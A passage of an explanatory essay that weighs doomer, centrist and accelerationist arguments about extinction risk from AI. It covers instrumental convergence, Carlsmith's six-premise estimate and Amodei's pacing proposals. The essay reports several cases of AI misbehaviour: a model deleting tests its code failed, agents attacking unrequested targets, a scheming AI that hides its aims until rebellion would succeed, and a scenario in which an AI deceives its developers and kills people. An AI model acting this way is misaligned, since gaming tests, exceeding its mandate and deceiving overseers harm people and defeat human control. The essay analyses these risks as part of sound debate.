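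But instrumental convergence requires a system to pursue long-range plans of its own, and greater ability does not by itself make a system do that. A robot that has five minutes to fetch one cup of coffee gains nothing by seizing a power station, because the attempt would take too long, would probably fail, and would give people a reason to switch it off. A system with an open-ended aim and a good chance of avoiding being stopped has a much stronger incentive to seize resources.

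Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the idea is too unclear to have made meaningful predictions, and that on its best interpretation it predicts AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also notes that sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence have a bad record. The coffee example shows clearly enough what would help an agent reach a goal. Arepo's complaint has more force when the example is used to forecast what a trained system will do, because it leaves out how strongly the system pursues that goal and what other goals it has.

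An AI might also seek power when doing so serves none of its goals. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that training, or a persona the model adopts, could leave it with this tendency. An AI that was good at hacking but bad at judging a wider plan might complete dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before that of a calculated takeover. People could be badly hurt, but the survivors of a bungled attempt would have a warning, which distinguishes this danger from the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

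### One goal or many

Amodei agrees that AI systems could turn on humanity, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he rejects the argument that they almost inevitably will. He thinks it relies on a hidden assumption that an AI pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal in a purely calculating way. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically more complicated and inherit a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from human writing.

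Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. He and others talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to follow. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred such things, would have just as much use for the atoms in human bodies.

This is true if human welfare is not among the hundred things. If it is, the result depends on how the AI weighs one thing against another. Suppose it divides resources *R* between people, who get *h*, and everything else, which gets *s*, and that it gives people's share a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If every unit of resources counts equally however many there are already, the AI maximises

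*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *s*, where *h* + *s* = *R*,

and gives everything to whichever side has the larger weight. At a weight of 49%, people get nothing. If extra units count for less and less, so that the AI maximises

*w* × log *h* + (1 − *w*) × log *s*,

the best division gives people *h* = *wR*. A weight of one in a million would then secure a millionth of the resources. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than two thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so people could live comfortably on it. They would still have lost nearly all control over the future, which counts as an existential catastrophe, and an AI might value something that only resembles human welfare.

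The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's description a straw man. He wrote that power is useful for a complicated set of goals as well as for a narrow one, and especially useful to an agent that is unsure of its ultimate goal. He doesn't think an AI has to coldly calculate outcomes to seek power, since one that followed an ideal of virtue could conclude that it ought to become more powerful. He expects current models to lose their psychological complexity as they lose their limitations, and compares this with what happens when people master a narrow field. The comparison supports only part of his claim, because a chess grandmaster plays more efficiently than a beginner but does not care about fewer things in life.

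The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Amodei draws conclusions about vastly superhuman AI from today's models. He argued that once AI systems automate AI research, they might make many years of progress in one year, and the methods could change so much that present evidence would be only weakly relevant. He expects the resulting systems to be far better at pursuing long-range goals, and often to act in ways people could not understand even after a long investigation. Greenblatt accepts that some people who put the risk very high are sensationalist, but he thinks Amodei uses them to dismiss high estimates in general.

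Amodei's evidence is a good reason to doubt that single-minded power-seeking is inevitable. It gives much less assurance about systems that other AIs build using new methods, but Greenblatt and Mowshowitz have no direct evidence about those systems either.

### Whether a superintelligence would win

Somebody playing chess against a far stronger program can't predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly predict that humans would lose a conflict with superintelligence, even though they can't predict how. *The Problem* asks readers to imagine, at the least, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do nearly two hundred years' work in a week. MIRI compares the resulting conflict to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one.

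Thinking faster does not make cells grow faster or factories get built faster. If knowledge comes only from observation and experiment, as Pinker says, two hundred years of thought in a week would produce far less than two hundred years of science. The AI would also depend on people for chips and electricity, and according to Robbins, Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse.

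Stories about AI takeover tend to leave out what could go wrong for the AI. It might lack a suitable laboratory, or a pathogen it designed but could not test might fail. Soldiers could fight back, and engineers could cut the power. Obstacles like these would affect many plans at once, so an AI with a thousand plans would not necessarily have a thousand independent chances of success.

Alexander's answer, in Robbins's account, is that people will hand power over to the machines. That happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario that he, Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with one of its endings. The AI waits until alignment looks solved, presides over cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after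 the survivors. An AI in that position would no longer need people to keep it running, so the scenario addresses Pinker's point about dependence. But it also requires people to let the AI acquire an industrial base and to fail to discover its intentions in the meantime.

Another objection is that humanity may face many AIs rather than one. A commenter on *The Problem* expects many AI designs to form competing firms, and argues that markets can make self-interested agents serve other people's interests. One reply is that the agents may be copies of a few models, with the same aims and strong reasons to cooperate. Another is that economic competition could itself ruin people. Systems much smarter than any present company could legally take nearly everything through lobbying, manipulative advertising and contracts with small print. That would also be a catastrophe, though a slower one than the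 book's title suggests, and people might have time to resist it.

### The first serious failure

Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they cannot learn from one that leaves them dead or powerless. *The Problem* therefore says that researchers must solve many alignment problems on the "first critical try". It adds that some of those problems do not naturally appear in the weaker systems that researchers can study safely.

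In the discussion under that post, Yudkowsky compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. However much the keepers learn from the harmless baby, they have to rely on those lessons the first time the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or in ten years. He then imagined two dozen differences between AI that people can safely study and AI that could kill them. Careful researchers might see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, but they would first encounter the remaining six when a mistake would be fatal.

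Shlegeris agreed that no amount of testing could remove all the risk, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was making a stronger claim, that safety methods would probably fail when conditions changed. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether an AI safety method would carry over depends on whether it is sensitive to what changes. Another participant contrasted cars, which manufacturers can crash in nearly realistic conditions, with satellites, which engineers cannot fully test on the ground. Christiano had earlier agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn from experiments and failures before it.

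Shlegeris worries most about an AI that is already working against its developers. It might behave well only as long as a rebellion would fail, which would make tests of its behavior misleading. If weaker systems are not scheming, he sees no particular reason why methods that prevent scheming should stop working just when takeover becomes possible. Yudkowsky replied that the methods were already failing. He said that Anthropic's Sonnet model had been deleting tests that its code did not pass instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had halted development to find a solution.

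This part of the argument is hard to test. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the critiques in its *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. Yudkowsky treats misbehaviour by weak models as evidence for his view, but would take little comfort from their good behaviour. This is partly justified, because a harmless AI and one that was hiding its aims would both behave well. But that means good behaviour isn't evidence of hidden aims either, so confidence in his view has to come from the other premises.

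### Why the estimates exceed 95%

Soares and Yudkowsky think catastrophe is the default outcome and survival would need a special explanation. Soares dislikes even the word "risk" for what he expects. He has said that people in a car speeding towards a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk"; they shout at the driver to stop.

The choice of default can greatly change the estimated probability of catastrophe. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For that chance to reach 95%, each premise would need a probability of about 99%, and the objections to the premises make that hard to justify.

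One can also treat catastrophe as the default and list what survival requires. Somebody has to find a working alignment method, and it has to succeed on the first critical try. The leading company has to adopt it, its competitors have to do the same, and nobody can build an unsafe system later. If each of these five conditions has a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, humanity has about a 3% chance of surviving, so the chance of catastrophe is about 97%. A person could feel moderate and uncertain at each step of either calculation and still get 59% from one and 97% from the other.

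Carlsmith used the first approach in a 2021 report, multiplying the probabilities of six steps to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. Soares objected that this method is biased towards low answers, because there may be other routes to catastrophe and because people tend to underrate how much one step makes the next more likely. The same criticism applies in the other direction, because there may be several ways to survive and meeting one condition may make another more likely. For example, a government determined enough to restrain one reckless company would probably restrain the rest. An AI might also turn out to be safe enough without anyone finding a general solution to alignment.

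Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, suspects that some of the confidence comes from a bad habit of thought. People worried about AI, she wrote, tend to treat any force, however small, as unlimited. If there is some pressure to build AI that acts on its own, they assume such AI will arrive at once and be fully autonomous. If a regulation would not stop every dangerous project, they treat it as worthless. Real forces have definite sizes, and other forces oppose them. Grace added that her diagnosis might well be unfair.

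Grace's point fits some of the premises better than others. Instrumental convergence would give an AI some reason to resist shutdown, but its dislike of harming people or the risk of being caught could outweigh that reason. Commercial pressure to build AI is strong, but companies do sometimes delay products. But even limited pressures can be enough to cause catastrophe if little opposes them. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Grace's point argued that extra years or less frightening early systems help only if there is a plausible way to use them, because somebody still has to solve alignment. One defender of *The Problem* said that the overconfident people were those who thought they could predict what a few years with near-human AI would be like.

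That shifts the burden of proof without meeting it. If nobody can predict those years, they might go badly, but ignorance about them is a poor basis for putting the chance of survival below 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares need good reason to think that nearly every path fails from the same cause to defend so low a figure. Their main candidate is that lessons from safe systems will not carry over to dangerous ones, and Shlegeris disputes that claim.

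### Doomers who are less certain

Doomers with estimates between about 50% and 80% accept much of this argument, but many of them think people could avoid catastrophe with enough time and care. Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, is one of them. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview, he and Alexander went through their *AI 2027* scenario month by month. It has two endings, which start from the same dangerous AI and depend on what the leading American company decides to do. In one, the company finds signs that its AI is working against it but presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives.

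Greenblatt's estimate of the risk depends heavily on how much time developers have to work on safety. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%, a little below the usual doomer range. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its competitors, he would put it at perhaps 20%, which he still considers high. He thinks a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, would make it substantially lower, but he doesn't expect anyone to have such a lead. Developers could use the time partly to have AI systems help with safety research.

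A critic of *The Problem* similarly estimated that takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years with near-human AI before superintelligence, and complained that MIRI had left this possibility out. *The Problem* asserted that AI vastly outstrips people as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. Another participant, who defended the broader argument, conceded that this was hyperbole. Chess programs, for instance, took years to get from competent play to beating the best humans.

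Yudkowsky doubts that a few more years would change the outcome. He thinks Anthropic would fail even with two extra years to test its ideas, because fewer than two-thirds of its solutions would carry over to superintelligence, and even two-thirds would not be enough. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, then, see a race between companies as a large part of the danger because it uses up time in which the companies might succeed, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it mainly brings the catastrophe closer.

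## The centrist argument that the risk is serious but can be reduced

Centrists accept much of the doomers' account of how AI could go wrong, but they are less sure of it. They think catastrophe is a real possibility, but that any of the account's premises could be false and that the total risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt also think that time and care would lower the risk, but centrists are more hopeful that people will take enough care, or that less care is needed.

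In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) jokes that people who can't keep all the complications in their heads "just make up a number". Carlsmith's six numbers are also guesses, but he gives a reason for each, so a reader who disagrees with his overall estimate can see which step they disagree with.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks how likely it is that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date because many readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His argument is a series of premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

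1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It will also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. He gave this 65%.
2. People will have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
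4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

He differs from the doomers mainly in his low figures for the third and fifth premises. He expected developers to find it very difficult to build a planning system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but he didn't think safety required that much, a view he also took in his later essay on AI motivations. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless a system was pretending to be safe. He thought such pretence was a fairly specific kind of behaviour that developers would be looking for.

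On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as a warning, and he thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He worried about how many companies and governments would be involved, because the least careful would go ahead and put pressure on the rest. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control, so he gave the fifth premise less than even odds.

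He also had doubts about the argument as a whole. It describes one very specific course of events, and he suspected that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong. And the people he talked to most about AI were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though he didn't change the six probabilities in the report. Fairly small changes to them would be enough, since adding 15 percentage points to each of the third, fourth and fifth premises gives 12%. His estimate was still in double digits in 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to work for Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives it as the chance that the technology companies like Anthropic are building destroys humanity's entire future, which is a broader event with no date attached.

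### Which premises move the total

The table below repeats the calculation with inputs that a doomer and an e/acc supporter might give. Those two columns are illustrations, not published estimates. The last column gives real answers from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked them about Carlsmith's premises, and Carlsmith (2023) reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

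| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Doomer (illustration) | E/acc supporter (illustration) | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 20% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
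| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 50% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 64% | 0.14% | 0.2% |

The doomer's total is almost 500 times the e/acc supporter's. None of the difference comes from the first two premises, because both expect powerful AI and expect others to want it. The third premise accounts for a factor of 4.5, the fourth for 3, the fifth for 18 and the sixth for about 2. If the doomer changed only the probability for the fifth premise, from 90% to 5%, the total would fall from 64% to less than 4%.

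Different illustrative inputs would give different factors, but the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on much the same premises. They thought the first three premises were more likely than he did, including the one about the difficulty of alignment, and the last three much less likely. The largest gap was again on the fifth, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. A person can therefore agree with doomers that alignment is hard and still think catastrophe is unlikely, if they expect people to stop a misbehaving AI long before it controls everything.

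Progress in AI since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely, but setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged raises Carlsmith's estimate to only about 10%.

The sixth premise depends partly on values. Someone who thinks AI successors could have a worthwhile future of their own may not regard the end of human control as a catastrophe, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters about ethics. He also doubted that an intelligent system would discover the right goals for itself. He pointed out that a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

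### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Carlsmith's report discusses Soares's objection to multiplying the probabilities of many premises. People are reluctant to call any single premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the product. They may also underrate the links between premises. For example, people who had just watched AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage might be much less confident than they are now that such systems could be stopped.

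The superforecasters' answers give this objection some support. Their figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but they put the chance of all six being true at 1%. The gap is in the direction Soares would expect, though part of it may come from how Good Judgment combined the answers, since the median answers to six questions need not multiply to the median answer about all six together.

Carlsmith replies that a single overall estimate can hide how many separate things have to happen, and that some events do need many conditions. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the versions agree. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the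 six premises were false, for instance if scientists built dangerous systems out of curiosity, and would add a percentage point or two for this.

When he put low and high values into the six premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The views of a mild sceptic and of someone close to being a doomer could both fall within that range. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the risk.

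### Amodei on risk and choice

Carlsmith had to predict what companies and governments would do, while Amodei, who runs one of the companies, writes mostly about what they should do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Whether a criminal can use it to make a biological weapon, he says, depends on the developers' safeguards and tests. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He doesn't think anyone can reduce the risks to zero, but he thinks the right choices can make them "very small".

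Measures like these would affect the probabilities of Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises. Halving all three would divide the total risk by eight, from 5% to 0.6% on Carlsmith's estimate and from 64% to 8% on the illustrative doomer's.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that good choices will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Doomers and centrists disagree about whether the same care would work on a system cleverer than the people testing it.

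Doomers also think the outcome depends on choices, but for Yudkowsky the choice that matters is whether to build superintelligence at all. Forecasting is still necessary if the outcome depends on choice rather than chance, because a forecaster has to guess how people will choose. Amodei presumably made such a guess when he put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

Amodei's view of how fast companies should go changed during 2026. In January he wanted only limited rules until the evidence of danger grew. He wrote that regulation often backfires and can coerce people who doubt the risk and may be right.

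By September Amodei was convinced that companies had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei thought an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

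Amodei still thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says slowing down would give society time to debate how to use AI, a reason that applied equally in 2023.

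He still opposes a complete stop, which he considers infeasible. He also argues that it would sacrifice great benefits and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says that he and his colleagues would stop if they no longer believed this.

### A mathematician takes up the question

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, came to the subject as an outsider. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won the same medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and that he is far too uncertain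 to persuade anyone of a particular position.

Tsimerman begins by arguing that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. This argument holds whether the total risk is 2% or 50%, but it depends on the 0.1-point reduction, which nobody knows how to measure. Tsimerman himself thinks that an international treaty to slow AI down would do far more in the short term.

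Gowers then considers why he had thought so little about the question. Part of him had resisted because he might come to believe that the chance of extinction within five years was something like 30%, and would then have to do something about it. He had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for fear of becoming a vegetarian. Carlsmith worried that the people he spent time with might have distorted his estimate, and reluctance like Gowers's can also distort an estimate by keeping it low.

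Next he sorts the arguments into layers. The first is whatever occurs to people when they start thinking about the subject, the second is the standard replies, the third is replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that never came out, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was not obvious it would have any. He now regards his arguments from that time as first-layer ones.

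The usual reply is instrumental convergence, as with the coffee-fetching robot. One response to that is that instrumental convergence matters little in a system without long-range goals, which brings the argument back to the kind of planning in Carlsmith's first premise.

Gowers had also learned more about what happened at Hugging Face, and found parts of it disturbing. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected. He hopes to nudge readers who hold his former view towards taking the risk seriously. He argues that anyone who dismisses it for first-layer reasons at least needs an answer to the second layer. That is a good argument against a confident estimate of zero, but it gives no basis for choosing between 5% and 50%.

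### Whether a 10% chance is reason enough to stop

Doomers can accept a centrist's estimate of the risk and still reject the centrist's response to it. They say a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe would already be far too high to justify continuing. Axios reported that the same objection spread in September 2026 to ordinary people, investors and lawmakers, who began asking why anyone was racing to build something that its own builders thought could destroy humanity.

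Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its benefits do not currently justify the danger. He supports the right kind of global ban on developing it until researchers understand much better how to do so safely. He still joined Anthropic, though he thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the AI race.

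If one company stops, the risk does not fall to zero, because its competitors carry on. Suppose the risk is 25% with Anthropic in the race. Leaving would make things worse if the risk without Anthropic were 27%, and better if it were 23%. Amodei thinks staying helps, because other companies copy good safety practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

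Samin argues in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic's participation makes everyone's death sooner and more likely. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate, so getting others to match them doesn't make up for getting them to go faster. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead by example from second place. Amodei's stories about recruits are some evidence that competitors copy one another, but they don't show whether the benefits of copying outweigh the harm from the extra speed.

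In an interview quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, described when he personally would stop building AI. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. If the evidence was unclear, he would first ask what stopping would achieve. Announcing a stop might prompt other companies to stop or governments to pass serious regulation, or people might laugh at "those crazy safety doomers" and continue.

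This defence is weaker for governments, because they can stop every company within their territory at once. A 10% risk is much closer to a sufficient reason for them to do so. Amodei has to rely on his claims that a general halt could not work and that authoritarian states would gain from it.

### Regulatory capture and hypocrisy

The charge of regulatory capture is a commercial version of the e/acc founders' complaint about gatekeepers. It holds that companies such as Anthropic support regulation because it would burden their rivals. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of this, and of hype and "doomerism".

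Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, makes a similar charge, but he wants regulators to be tougher on the whole industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would, for example, require competitors to adopt the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Amodei's own writing gives this charge some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an agreement that keeps every company in its current position would benefit whichever one is ahead.

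However, Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September plan. They would be unlikely to welcome a plan to crush their own companies, though they might not mind one that kept out newcomers. By November Amodei was also arguing that US states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Those rules would expose Anthropic to extra costs too. In any case, a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make AI safer.

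Karpf's objections to the details are harder to answer. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with much the same access as employees, and cites the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff beside them to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Amodei did call on governments to make the scheme compulsory for other leading companies, which answers the objection about government requirements better than the one about pay.

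Some critics see hypocrisy, arguing that people who believed these warnings would not be building the technology and getting rich from it. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down, and Karpf concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

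Carlsmith faced the same problem when he joined Anthropic. Part of his pay would be in company shares, and he recognised that a decision in favour of safety, such as leaving the AI race, could cost shareholders a lot of money. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question under review. Another Anthropic employee wrote in the discussion that owning shares hardly affected their decisions, and a reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

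Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* goes further than Karpf and treats the danger of extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. But people were arguing about the danger on LessWrong before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Gowers did not take it up to sell anything. A financial interest in AI also gives people a reason to play down its dangers, so if money has biased Amodei's estimate, the unbiased figure could be higher.

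## The effective-accelerationist argument for going faster

Accelerationists argue for speed on two grounds. The founders of e/acc start from physics and conclude that people should help intelligence spread through the universe, whether or not humans stay in charge of it. Andreessen starts from economic history and expects AI to make people richer and healthier. A person can accept one argument and reject the other, and the two conflict over whether a machine could have a stake in its own survival.

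Jezos and Bayeslord published the argument from physics in July 2022 as a list of short points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

1. The laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and spend it.
2. Living things are arrangements of this kind. Intelligence helps them find energy, and companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same.
3. These systems adapt best when they contain plenty of variety and nobody controls them from the top.
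4. People should therefore speed the process up, with no special loyalty to biological life.

Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Using it turns it into waste heat and produces entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out and unusable energy has become.

### What the physics predicts

The first step relies on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. (To dissipate energy is to turn it into waste heat.) *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post that works through England's equations, explains the background with a billiard table. A struck ball slows down and stops because friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. The atoms of the cloth could in principle all push together and set the ball rolling again, but this is absurdly unlikely. A rule that the physicist G. E. Crooks published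 in 1999 gives the odds:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^Δ*S*,

where Δ*S* is the entropy that the forward process produces, as a pure number. For a 170-gram ball moving at two metres a second, Δ*S* is about 8 × 10¹⁹, so nobody will ever see the reverse happen.

England used this rule to compare how likely a system is to end up in each of two states. The system must exchange heat with its surroundings, and something outside must do work on it, as when the Sun shines on the Earth. An end state is more likely if it is close to thermal equilibrium, the steps leading to it are easy, the system dissipates a lot of energy on the way there, and that amount varies little from one route to another. With everything else equal, more dissipation makes a state exponentially more likely. Jezos and Bayeslord repeat the claim about dissipation without the condition that everything else is equal.

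That condition rarely holds. The LessWrong post gives the example of a tree and its patch of soil, sealed off so that only light and heat can get through. Sunlight eventually becomes heat whether it lands on leaves or bare ground, so the tree barely changes how much heat is produced. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth and has no life. Whether a planet produces life depends on its chemistry, and a scientist who knew enough chemistry to fill in England's equation would have little need for it. The theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside supplies it with energy.

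If the goal were to produce entropy, life would also be a poor way to do it, because dropping nutrients into a black hole produces far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria.

This last objection holds against the 2022 wording, but Verdon, who writes as Jezos, has since shifted his emphasis. In a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast, he talked about capturing free energy and using it to survive and grow, which a black hole doesn't do. He also appealed to the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and said he was preparing papers with people from Friston's group. But Friston's "free energy" measures how badly a brain predicts what it senses, and in his theory brains minimise it. Verdon will have to show how that quantity relates to the energy in sunlight.

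Even if a theory correctly predicts where matter is heading, it does not follow that matter should get there quickly. Suppose the aim is for intelligent life to use as much of the Sun's energy as possible over the Sun's remaining five billion years or so. Waiting a century would lose one fifty-millionth of the total. If the wait reduced the chance of losing all intelligent life by one in a million, the expected gain by e/acc's own standard would be about fifty times the loss. Verdon warns that an asteroid could destroy a civilisation that had stopped advancing. This is a good argument against stopping for ever but a poor one for hurrying, because asteroids that large arrive many millions of years apart.

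### Variety, markets and central control

The argument for variety uses a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In a simplified version, a population contains several types, and offspring are always of the same type as their parents. Type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population and grows at a constant rate *fᵢ*, and the average growth rate is *f̄*. Types that grow faster than average gain share at the rate *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*), so the average itself rises at the rate

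d*f̄*/d*t* = Σ *pᵢ fᵢ* (*fᵢ* − *f̄*) = Var(*f*),

which is the variance of the growth rates. If half of an economy grows at 2% a year and half at 4%, the average is 3%, and selection raises it by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two halves grow at 0% and 6%, the average is still 3% but rises nine times as fast.

The algebra is the same for companies as for animals, but companies fit the assumptions badly. They copy each other, merge and change what they do, and how fast a company grows depends on its competitors and on the law. "Fitness" in the theorem means only growth, so a company that grows by lobbying, or by leaving other people to deal with its pollution, counts as an improvement.

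Jezos and Bayeslord have a better argument that doesn't depend on Fisher. They argue that an economy is too complicated for anyone to model, that information gets lost on its way up to the people in charge, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Economists have long made similar arguments against central planning. These arguments are good reasons to distrust detailed rules for a technology that changes every month, but they count for less against a few simple rules. Verdon now seems to accept this. He told Manifold that he used to favour complete decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. Since little information reaches the top, he said, only a little control should come back down. His example was the US Federal Reserve, which he described as making one choice and leaving the rest to companies.

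Hsu suggested to Verdon that doomers would accept as much variety as they could get, provided the chance of a very bad outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive inventions come from the extremes and a system too rigid to change will break when the world changes. But people make such trades all the time. Airlines can experiment with routes, fares and seats, but regulators don't let them experiment with the structural safety of their planes.

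Verdon also compares AI to the stock market, where people who take calculated risks get richer than people who don't invest. Investors can take such risks because one bad company doesn't ruin them. A bet with a 90% chance of tripling the stake and a 10% chance of losing it all multiplies the stake by 2.7 on average, but someone who bets everything 20 times in a row has only a 12% chance of having anything left. Most start-ups, like most stocks, can fail without much harm to anyone else, but if doomers are right about superintelligence, building it is like staking everything.

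### What counts as a catastrophe

Even if nature favoured the spread of intelligence, people would still need a reason to help. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body should feed younger living things. The LessWrong post adds that people who fall out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if humanity can choose whether to accelerate, the tendency can't be very strong. Verdon says in the same interview that nobody has the power to stop progress and that doomers might bring about a new dark age, so he must be exaggerating at least one of these claims.

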